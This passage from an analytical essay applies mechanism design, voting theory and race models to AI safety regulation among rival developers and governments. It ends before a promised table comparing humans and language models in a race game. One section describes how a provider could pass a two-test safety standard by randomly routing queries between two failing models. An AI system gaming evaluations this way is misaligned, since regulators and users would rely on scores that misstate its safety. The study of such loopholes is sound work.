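
Antitrust law might protect the scheme with a payment of 2 from side deals. If a laggard paid a leader 6 to slow down, a court would probably treat the deal harshly because the two are competitors. If Congress authorised the payment of 2 but left other side deals illegal, the developers would have good reason to believe that the scheme would stand, though they could still lobby Congress to change it.

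### Rules that survive disclosure

Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, set a standard for agreements in which the parties learn from each other before committing. They have in mind two firms that exchange information in non-binding talks about a joint venture and then decide whether to sign. A decision rule is *posterior implementable* if each party is still content with its own message after seeing the other's message and drawing conclusions from it.

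Telling the whole truth usually fails this test because a party that learns exactly what the other knows will often wish it had said something else. The test is easier to pass if each party can send only a few possible messages, such as whether a model is above or below a threshold, but the decision then cannot respond to finer differences. Green and Laffont study a model with two options, no payments, and private information that can take any value within a range. They show that in this model far fewer decision rules pass this test than pass the usual test of incentive compatibility.

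The scheme with a payment of 2 fails the test even if nobody can renegotiate. A Low developer that sees its rival claim High gets 2, but knows it would have got 7 by also claiming High. No other payment works, because the laggard regrets its honesty unless it receives at least 7, and a leader asked to pay more than 5 would rather have claimed Low and accepted the revision. If the leader can still refuse to sign after seeing the laggard's claim, it will pay nothing.

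The plain vote passes the test, because no developer could do better by changing only its own vote. But two developers may want to change their votes together. If both vote no, each can infer that the other is High, and both would gain 3 by voting again and accepting the revision. A Low developer that expected a second vote would then vote no in the first, hoping to be taken for High, because that would be worth at least 3.5 to it, compared with 1.5 for an honest yes. So even a simple vote depends on the parties being able to treat a refusal as final.

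### Taxes and tests for developers with private beliefs

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model AI regulation in which the developer has private information but no veto. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm its system might do, and the regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is.

If the regulator and the developer agreed about the risks, the regulator could tax the developer for whatever damage the system caused, and the developer would then weigh that damage as society does. But a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay less tax. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer 10. The regulator expects it to cause harm worth 15, and the developer expects harm worth 5. The developer will release the system because it still expects to gain 5 after the tax.

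The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects, and adjust the tax for each developer's optimism. But it would have to know what each developer believed. More optimistic developers would pay more, so they would pretend to be pessimists. This is the same problem as with A and B, where a developer that would benefit from the revision pretends to need compensation.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage procedure solves the problem in their model. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the system to a set number of test users. It then uses the results to approve a full release or order the system's withdrawal. Neither decision depends on what the developer claims to believe, so the developer gains nothing by lying. The procedure also works when the developer's liability is capped. A cap further weakens a damage tax because the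 developer ignores any harm above it. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of limited testing.

This result is less helpful when the hidden information concerns capability. Testing is valuable in the model because neither side knows how harmful the system is, and both learn from the results. But a developer with a powerful internal system knows something the regulator doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues think liability for damage works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two broadly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce it. A limit on test users also doesn't restrict a system that its developer uses only in-house.

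Competition between developers may make honesty harder to obtain. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), describes a model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. In this model, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from firms, and beneficial innovations are less likely to be approved.

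Singh and colleagues have worked out which standards a regulator can enforce perfectly with their menu of licences. They prove that a suitable menu exists only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary. Mathematicians call a set with both properties a *credal set*.)

Checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a standard requires a score above 85% on each of two safety tests. One model scores 80% and 100%, and another scores 100% and 80%, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random averages 90% on each test and passes, although neither model has improved. If the regulator changes the menu to keep out such mixtures, it will also keep out some providers that meet the standard. The regulator could avoid this by setting a threshold for a weighted average of the two scores,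 but a good result on one test could then offset a poor one on the other.

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. The non-compliant classifier, which often relied on the picture's background, could not earn back its entry fee of 15, while the compliant classifier's licence rose to the maximum value of 250. The menu could separate the two because it tied the reward to test results, which are harder to fake than a claim. But their model leaves out rivalry between providers, so it does not solve the problem for A and B.

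### What could serve as payment

A government could offer developers legal protection instead of money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to submit to private oversight bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. A developer that met these bodies' heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because the scheme would be a voluntary alternative to existing law, a developer would join only if it valued the protection more than it disliked the oversight.

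Liability protection could be cheaper than cash because its value depends on the developer's type. A more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands, so its developer has more to fear from lawsuits. Suppose the protection is worth 1 to a High developer and 0 to a Low one, and costs the public the same amount. Offering it would then be enough to win both types' consent to the revision, at an expected cost of 1 for the pair instead of 2 with cash.

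Access to publicly funded computing power would probably be less effective. It is likely to be worth most to a developer that is short of computing power, which may well be the laggard. Unless the government restricted the access to safety research, it would also speed up the work the revision was meant to slow.

Phased deadlines, like those in the EU's AI Act, can make new rules easier to accept, but they do not always win consent. If a delay halved every gain and loss in the example, a High developer would expect to lose 0.5 instead of 1 and would still refuse. The delay would have to help leaders in particular to change that developer's vote. Suppose it let a leader profit from its lead for longer, which cut the leader's loss from 5 to 3. If equal developers still gained 3 each, a High developer would expect to break even.

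An exemption for models that developers have already trained could have this effect. A developer without such a model gains nothing from the exemption, so a Low developer cannot benefit from it by claiming to be High. If the exemption shifts 2 from the laggard to the leader and changes nothing when the developers are equal, the leader loses 3 and the laggard gains 5. A High developer then expects to gain 0 and a Low developer expects to gain 4, so both can accept the revision every time, and they share the full joint gain of 4 without a subsidy.

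The exemption does better than the best balanced scheme, which relies on developers' reports, because it depends on what a developer actually has. In practice, though, the exemption would probably reduce the joint gain by leaving the most capable existing models outside the stricter rules.

### Objections to paying for restraint

Payments and exemptions can encourage the behaviour the rules are meant to prevent. If developers expected an exemption for existing models, they would hurry to finish training before the cut-off date. Protection from lawsuits could also make a developer less careful about misuse, and it would most benefit the developers whose models could do the most harm. Ball's proposal limits this danger by requiring a higher standard of care in return, but this safeguard depends on how well the responsible bodies check that developers meet the standard. The scheme in which a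 High developer pays 2 is less open to this objection because it charges the leader.

Payments and exemptions can also favour established companies. A subsidy for current frontier developers would not help a company that hoped to become one, and might encourage others to exaggerate their capabilities to qualify. An exemption for existing models would help only the companies that already had them. Guerreiro and colleagues warn more generally that dominant firms may shape regulation to suit themselves. Companies negotiating over payments would have even more influence over the terms, since they could threaten to refuse the agreement.

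A more basic objection is that safety rules should not be for sale, because they protect people who take no part in the bargaining. Under the scheme with a payment of 2, the current rules stay in force half the time. When that happens, one developer compensates the other, and the public gets neither the stricter rules nor the money. Paying a company to accept a limit also implies that it was entitled to operate without one.

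Myerson's analysis gives some support to this objection, because it shows that how much private information hinders efficient trade depends on who holds the initial right. No honest plan can guarantee an efficient sale when the object belongs to the person who values it at $0 or $80. But a fixed price of $50 works if the owner is the person who values it at $20 or $100, because the object then changes hands exactly when the other person values it more.

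The starting point matters just as much for A and B. They need payments to adopt the stricter rules. But if those rules were already in force, neither type would vote to repeal them, and the developers would get the full joint gain of 4 without any payments. Within one country, a legislature can change the starting point by passing the stricter rules itself, but a treaty between the United States and China might have to include something that each side wants.

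## Can a voting rule keep every veto and still use what each party knows?

Payments and exemptions deal with conflicts of interest, but parties that want the same outcome can still disagree because each has seen different evidence. Suppose two developers and a regulator are considering a new safety test for frontier models. All three want to adopt it if it catches dangerous models and reject it if it gives false reassurance. One developer has tried the test on an internal model, the other has looked for ways to cheat it, and the regulator has seen results from smaller companies. Even voting rules that give everyone a veto differ in how much of this evidence affects the decision.

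### Why unanimity wastes evidence

Suppose a revision is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of three voters has a private piece of evidence, called a *signal*, which is right with probability 2/3. The signals are independent, and the voters think adopting a bad revision is as harmful as rejecting a good one. If they could pool their signals, they would adopt the revision when at least two were favourable, and they would be right 74.1% of the time.

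Now suppose the voters can't talk and the revision needs three yes votes. A voter with an unfavourable signal can change the result by voting no only if both of the others vote yes. Game theorists call such a vote *pivotal*, and a rational voter considers only the cases in which its vote is pivotal. If the others vote according to their signals, two yes votes mean two favourable signals. Given those and the voter's own unfavourable signal, the revision is good with probability 2/3, so the voter should vote yes despite its own evidence.

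If everyone did this, however, a yes vote would no longer show that the voter had a favourable signal. In equilibrium, a voter with an unfavourable signal votes yes with a probability α that leaves it indifferent between yes and no:

⅓ × ((2 + α)/3)² = ⅔ × ((1 + 2α)/3)².

The left side is the probability, given the unfavourable signal, that the revision is good and both of the other voters vote yes. The right side is the same probability for a bad revision. The solution is α ≈ 0.32, so voters who see the unfavourable signal vote yes anyway about a third of the time. The group then makes the right choice 65.0% of the time, slightly less often than one voter deciding alone (66.7%).

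Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

Voters are sensible to suppress some of their evidence when any unfavourable vote blocks a revision. As Feddersen explains in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the jury vote*, a unanimous jury of naive voters would almost always acquit the guilty. In the example, nine voters who simply followed their signals would adopt a good revision less than 3% of the time.

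### Adding a third option

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes letting each voter consent, dissent or veto. The group adopts the revision if enough voters consent and nobody vetoes. A voter can therefore report unfavourable evidence without blocking the revision.

With three voters and a quorum of two, voters with favourable signals consent and the others dissent. A voter's choice between consenting and dissenting matters only when exactly one of the other two consents. The other two signals then cancel out, so the voter should follow its own signal. A veto changes the result that a dissent would give only when both of the others consent, and then the evidence as a whole favours adoption. A voter who shares the common aim therefore has no reason to veto, and the group always makes the decision that its pooled signals support.

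The table compares the two rules for three voters and for nine, with a quorum of five in the larger group.

| Voters and rule | Adopts a good revision | Adopts a bad revision | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity | 46% | 16% | 65% |
| Three, with a third option | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| Nine, unanimity | 49% | 22% | 63% |
| Nine, with a third option | 86% | 14% | 86% |

Bouton and colleagues say that three voters under unanimity make the right decision about 88% of the time. In their equilibrium, the voters are right 65.0% of the time, and 88% is only the ratio of that rate to the 74.1% that pooled signals achieve.

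In the smaller group, the three-option rule also lets through more bad revisions, which is acceptable only because the example treats both mistakes as equally harmful. A group that feared bad revisions more could set a higher quorum. The quorum should also be higher if unfavourable signals are more reliable than favourable ones. If a single unfavourable signal outweighs all the favourable ones combined, its holder should veto, so plain unanimity works as well as the three-option rule. Proof that an unsafe model can pass the proposed safety test might be such a signal.

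Bouton and colleagues also allow for voters who oppose the revision for private reasons and always veto it. The other voters can ignore this possibility because their votes matter only if nobody vetoes. Even after seeing their own evidence, nobody has reason to object to replacing unanimity with the three-option rule, since everyone keeps a veto and decisions improve when nobody vetoes.

The improvement is not guaranteed, because the three-option rule has a second equilibrium that works exactly like unanimity. If nobody ever dissents, the quorum is always met unless someone vetoes. Dissenting then has the same effect as consenting, so a veto is the only way to act on unfavourable evidence. Bouton and colleagues consider this equilibrium unlikely, because it no longer holds if voters dissent even occasionally.

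Their result is simplest when the voters share an aim and are equally cautious. They also compared the rules across a fine grid of cases with three voters who differ in caution. The three-option rule did better than unanimity in every case, but in some cases another procedure would have done better still.

The United Nations Security Council uses a similar rule. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The UN Charter seems to require all five to vote in favour, but the Council came to accept that an abstention doesn't count as a veto. From 1946 to 1997 it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without the support of all five. These figures show that states will accept a middle option while keeping their vetoes, but not that the Council used its members' evidence better, because governments abstain for many reasons.

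### What happened in the laboratory

Bouton and colleagues tested the rules on students at the University of Bonn (*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, 2016). Each of the 48 sessions had 18 people and 50 rounds. In each round, a computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar and showed each person one ball from it, and then groups of nine voted on which jar it was. Depending on the session, choosing blue required unanimity, a majority and no vetoes, or a simple majority. (A fourth set of sessions used the three-option rule with different labels.) Everyone in a group earned 100 tokens for a correct decision and 10 for a wrong one.

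In half of the sessions, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the other half, red balls made up 30% of the red jar and only 1% of the blue one, so a red ball was close to proof of a red jar. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds, with the theory's predictions in brackets.

| Rule | Equally reliable signals | Red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3 (34.0) | 10.0 (6.3) |
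| Majority with vetoes | 12.7 (9.9) | 13.3 (6.3) |
| Simple majority | 12.3 (9.9) | 29.3 (24.2) |

With equally reliable signals, even a group that pooled all its evidence would have been wrong 9.9% of the time. The three-option rule therefore added about 3 percentage points of avoidable error, and unanimity added 28. The groups evidently did not play the equilibrium that works like unanimity. When a red ball was decisive, unanimity and the three-option rule did not differ statistically significantly, as the theory predicts.

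Under unanimity, people voted against their own evidence less often than they should have. Those who saw a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, twice the predicted rate, and nearly all the resulting mistakes were failures to choose blue. In an earlier jury experiment with groups of three or six, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many subjects also went against their own evidence and voted to convict. Even so, the working-paper version, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (2000), reports that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. If AI companies and regulators behave like these subjects, unanimity will rarely let a bad revision through but will often block a good one.

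The three-option rule is most useful when the parties cannot talk freely. If they can talk and have the same aim, they can tell each other what they know and then vote unanimously for the best choice. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) summarises experiments in which discussion before the vote largely closed the gap between majority rule and unanimity. AI developers cannot rely on this, because antitrust law and trade secrecy limit what they can discuss, and officials may hold classified evidence.

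Breitmoser and Valasek also found a setting in which unanimity works better than majority rule. They gave each subject a small bonus for voting for one particular option, whatever the group chose, much as a politician might gain from casting a popular vote. Under majority rule, between 20% and 26% of subjects misled the others into voting for the unrewarded option and took the bonus themselves. Under unanimity almost nobody did, because the group could choose the unrewarded option only if everyone gave up the bonus.

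The three-option rule would allow the same trick, since a revision can pass without everyone's consent. A company that wanted stricter rules but did not want to offend a government that opposed them could dissent in public and hope the others reached the quorum. A secret ballot would make this much less tempting.

### Why groups keep unanimity

Majority rule would use the evidence well and stop any one party from blocking everyone else. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) explains why groups of sovereign states often reject it anyway. No court or police force can make a state comply after it loses a vote. Majority rule must therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning the losing side complies because it values future cooperation more than the gain from defecting now.

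For example, suppose three countries vote every year on a joint measure that works only if all of them take part. Each is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 5 from it, independently of the others. When two countries gain and one loses, the group gains 1 in total, so majority rule gives the best results on average. Each country can expect 0.5 a year under majority rule and 0.375 under unanimity.

A country that has just lost a vote can avoid a loss of 5 by refusing to take part. If cooperation then ends for good, it loses 0.5 a year starting next year. If it values each year's payoffs at 90% of the previous year's, those future losses are worth 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 today. This is less than 5, so the country refuses and majority rule collapses. Unanimity survives because it never requires a country to act against its own interest.

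Majority rule would survive if the countries valued next year's payoffs at 91% or more of this year's. More frequent votes would also help, because each country would have more future decisions at stake. Majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, since cooperation is then worth more to all of them. Maggi and Morelli also find that moderately patient groups do best when they decide technical matters by majority and sensitive ones unanimously, as the European Union does. By the same reasoning, governments might accept majority votes on how to measure computing power long before they accepted them on how much each country may use.

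Compensating outvoted members can make majority rule easier to sustain, but it gives members a reason to exaggerate their opposition, just as paying High developers gives Low developers a reason to pose as High.

The three-option rule largely avoids the enforcement problem, because a party that expects to lose from a revision can veto it. A party that dissents because of unfavourable evidence still has reason to comply if the revision passes, since it can infer from the result that most of the others had favourable evidence.

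### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves show how slowly a group can move under a consensus rule. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Bouton and colleagues point out that consensus is strategically the same as unanimity, with silence counting as consent.

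After a week of talks in December 2021, the members agreed only to continue negotiating. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*. Switzerland's disarmament ambassador warned that the technology might outpace the diplomats.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members agreed to start drafting rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members settled on "develop". A group of experts has two years to write a text and recommend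 whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

The public record contains simpler explanations for the delay than private information. The opponents said openly that existing humanitarian law was enough, as Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports. Russia also objected to the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of procedural disputes. Private information may still have contributed, since governments conceal what their weapons can do and cannot easily check what others have.

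Unanimity can cause delay even when nobody has secrets. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who publicly vow to reject any deal that gives them less than a certain share. Some vows fail, for instance because a negotiator can use new facts as an excuse to back down. A negotiator can therefore gain by demanding a lot and hoping that the others give way, but if too many vows hold, the talks stall. Under unanimity an equilibrium with delay always exists, and delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. If the group can proceed without even one member, this delay disappears in the model, because a negotiator who demands too much gets left out. When negotiators do have secrets, they also have the incentive to hold out that Piazolo and Vanberg found.

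A third option would probably not have produced binding rules in Geneva. It might have helped governments that had doubts but were willing to go along with the rest. The United States and Russia could still have vetoed the proposal. Al Bayan reports that some observers favour negotiating outside the convention if consensus keeps blocking a treaty. The willing states could then agree on binding rules, but these would not cover the major military powers that stayed out.

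### When a developer would lose its lead

The three-option rule has the same limitation for A and B. Suppose they and a regulator vote with a quorum of two, and each has a signal, right with probability 2/3, about whether the stricter rules would work. The regulator in the original example wanted the revision in every case, but this one wants it only if the rules would work. If the rules work, the developers' payoffs are the same as before. If they don't, two Low developers lose 3 each and a High developer gains nothing.

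A High developer vetoes the revision regardless of its evidence, because it expects to lose even if the rules work. At least one developer is High in three-quarters of cases, so the three-option rule can help only in the remaining quarter. In that quarter, the rule raises the chance of a right decision from 65% to 74%. Averaged over all cases, it raises the developers' expected joint gain from about 0.22 to 0.36. The rule would be much more useful alongside a payment or exemption that removed a High developer's reason to veto.

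The other parties also cannot tell whether a party vetoed the revision because it has decisive evidence against it or because it wants to protect a lead. Requiring the party to give reasons would help only if somebody could check them, but the best evidence about a new safety test may come from a model that no outsider has seen.

Even without vetoes, the parties may have fewer independent pieces of evidence than votes. Bouton and colleagues assume the signals are independent, but developers and regulators often rely on the same benchmarks and the same few outside evaluators. If all three voters relied on the same test, their votes would contain no more information than a single signal, and they would be right two-thirds of the time under either rule.

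## Does knowing rivals' capabilities make restraint easier?

If A and B could see each other's capabilities before voting, two High developers would both accept the revision. It would pass whenever A and B had equal capabilities, which is half the time, and their expected joint gain would rise from 1.5 to 3. Neither type would do worse than in the plain vote.

This calculation assumes that someone enforces the revision, but the pacing proposals of 2026 rely largely on companies restraining themselves. It also assumes that A and B behave as before if the vote fails, but a developer that learned it was just behind its rival might well train faster. Economists and political scientists who have modelled such races disagree about whether openness about capabilities encourages restraint.

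### Restraint between firms that watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

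A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. In this model, pacing means both firms move along the threshold at speed g, so they keep improving but never run the risk.

Suppose first that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, and that the hazard (the rate at which disaster occurs above the threshold) is constant. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot pace forever, because either could do better by racing, whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slowed.

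Between these limits both are equilibria, and the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead has just reached the threshold. If it expects its rival to catch up and then pace, it slows down and both stay safe. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it races too, because racing would earn it 0.3448 per unit of its current profit and slowing down would earn it 0.3396. Even if the leader can see exactly where the rival stands, it can't determine from that alone which of these to expect.

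### How long can a model stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore has L units of time before its rival can react. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and the rival can never catch up because both now race at the same top speed.

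The question is whether this lead is worth the danger. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Measured against current profit, pacing forever is worth

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Let B(L) be the value of secretly racing against a rival that paces until it notices and then races too. In the middle range of hazards, the firms can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than L\*, the lag at which

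B(L\*) = P(0).

For a worked example with invented figures, take α = 1, β = 0.6, g = 0.5, r = 1 and a constant hazard λ. Pacing is then worth 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.25, and cheating is worth

B(L) = 1/(0.3 + λ) − e^(−(0.3 + λ)L) × [1/(0.3 + λ) − 1/(0.6 + λ)].

With no lag, this equals 1/(0.6 + λ), the value of racing when the rival joins in at once. As the lag grows, it approaches 1/(0.3 + λ), the value of racing when the rival never notices. When λ is 0.3, these values are 1.11 and 1.67, so pacing is better than racing if the rival notices at once, but worse if the rival never notices. The two options are equal when B(L\*) = 1.25, which gives e^(−0.6L\*) = 0.75, so L\* is about 0.48.

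| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one unit of time above the threshold | Racing, noticed at once | Racing, never noticed | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.43 | 2.50 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.2 | 18% | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.11 | 1.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.91 | 1.25 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.5 or more, racing is so dangerous that a firm would not race even if its rival would never find out. At 0.1, racing is safe enough that a firm would race even with perfect visibility. Disclosure therefore matters only between these two levels. If developers think the danger is small, showing them each other's models will not persuade them to slow down.

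The lower limit falls when rivalry is fiercer, because the firms then gain less from advancing together. If β were 0.9 instead of 0.6, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.05 instead of 0.2. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms took account of harm to everyone else.

A unit of time here is however long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability, which multiplies its profit by about 2.7 if its rival stands still. If that takes a year, a lag of 0.48 is a little under six months. If it takes three months, and the danger and discounting speed up to match, the same lag is about six weeks. Outsiders may have learned about some of the internal Anthropic models in METR's autumn report roughly four months after training ended. At a hazard of 0.3, that delay would be short enough for pacing if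 the unit is a year, but far too long if it is three months.

Faster safety research makes secrecy less harmful. If the threshold advanced at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.3 would rise from 0.48 to about 1.07. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest shortening the lag, for instance with an embedded evaluator that tracks internal research. But they find that joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so although a shorter lag can make pacing possible, the firms still have to expect each other to pace.

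### Learning that a rival is close

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach a less favourable conclusion about disclosure. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each state's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ, and each chooses once how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces a state's performance in the race by one unit.

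The state that performs better is more likely to win, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much more likely. At m = 0 the winner is random. At m = 6, a lead in performance of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

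The paper compares three situations: neither state knows either capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. The effect of disclosure is clearest in a perfectly decisive race, which the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, a leader with a smaller lead has to give up more safety to stay ahead. If η is 0.9 and capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two states' capabilities divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.1 means an 89% chance of disaster, a gap of 0.45 means 50%, and a gap of 0.9 or more means none.

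If capabilities are private, each state's safety level depends on its own capability alone. A state with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.26, and one with 1.5 chooses 0.79, because the stronger state is more confident of winning. Disclosure thus makes some races calmer and others more dangerous, and its average effect depends on how widely capabilities vary. The following risks of disaster come from the paper's formulas for a perfectly decisive race, with η still at 0.9:

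| Highest possible capability, μ | Neither knows its own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities are private, disasters come mainly from races between two weak states, whereas when they are public, disasters come from races between closely matched states, whether weak or strong. As the range of capabilities widens, races between two weak states become rare faster than races between closely matched ones, so disclosure starts to look worse than secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this happens when μ exceeds ((η + 1)³ + η²)/3η, which is about 2.84 here. Their formulas for the states' safety levels, which the table uses, give a threshold of about 1.44.

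Disclosure is safer in less decisive races. In the paper's main simulation, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous than disclosure when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. Two close rivals in an uncertain race know that cutting corners would improve their chances only slightly, so they stop doing it. As m approaches 0, nobody takes any risk, whatever they know.

The world is often safest when neither state knows even its own capability. That would not work as a policy for AI, because a developer cannot avoid learning roughly what its own models can do.

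The paper illustrates both effects of disclosure with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving what it had. The United States feared it was far behind and built quickly, but by 1961 it turned out to have 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Honest disclosure might have slowed that race. In the race to launch a satellite, however, disclosure sped up the competition. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was a close second, and the government hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases show that both reactions are plausible, but the states had many other motives, and a few chosen examples cannot establish which reaction is more common.

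A wide gap also may not calm a race. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race riskier if enmity is high. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact is self-enforcing depends on the size of the gap, so the parties would need to know roughly how wide it is before designing one.

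### Faster monitoring among rivals who distrust each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption, made in the models discussed so far, that each side would respond sensibly to what it saw. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and the danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival were not advancing. A firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. But if the news is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and still faces the danger its rival is creating.

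In the paper's main example, a joint stop is worth 10 per unit of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never responds is worth 0.74. If a stop takes on average more than 15 units of time to become visible, racing forever is an equilibrium, even though both firms would be far better off if both stopped. If the average lag is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

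This changes if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. (Such a low figure can still matter because a joint stop is worth so much more than racing.) Better monitoring then has an uneven effect:

| Average time before a stop becomes visible | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Both firms stop at once, or both race forever |
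| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Both firms race forever |
| Less than 0.56 units | Stopping first can pay, and racing forever becomes less likely |

With slow monitoring, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped may be in danger for a long time, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. Faster monitoring makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and neither does. A firm benefits from stopping first only when monitoring is faster still, because a willing rival will then follow almost immediately. Even with instant monitoring, the paper's bound allows up to a 30% chance that two firms both willing to stop will race forever.

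In this example, the perverse effect appears only if each firm thinks there is about a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above that range, faster monitoring never rules out stopping, and below about 5%, no amount of monitoring helps. Modest improvements in monitoring may therefore achieve little between rivals who deeply distrust each other, such as companies in two hostile countries.

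### People and language models in a race game

Experiments give some idea of how people react when they can see a rival's progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

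The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

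The history of the race better predicted players' choices. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. This pattern did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The researchers examined these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

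In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. They compared 420 of the models' races, each seen from one player's side, with 340 from the human experiment. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

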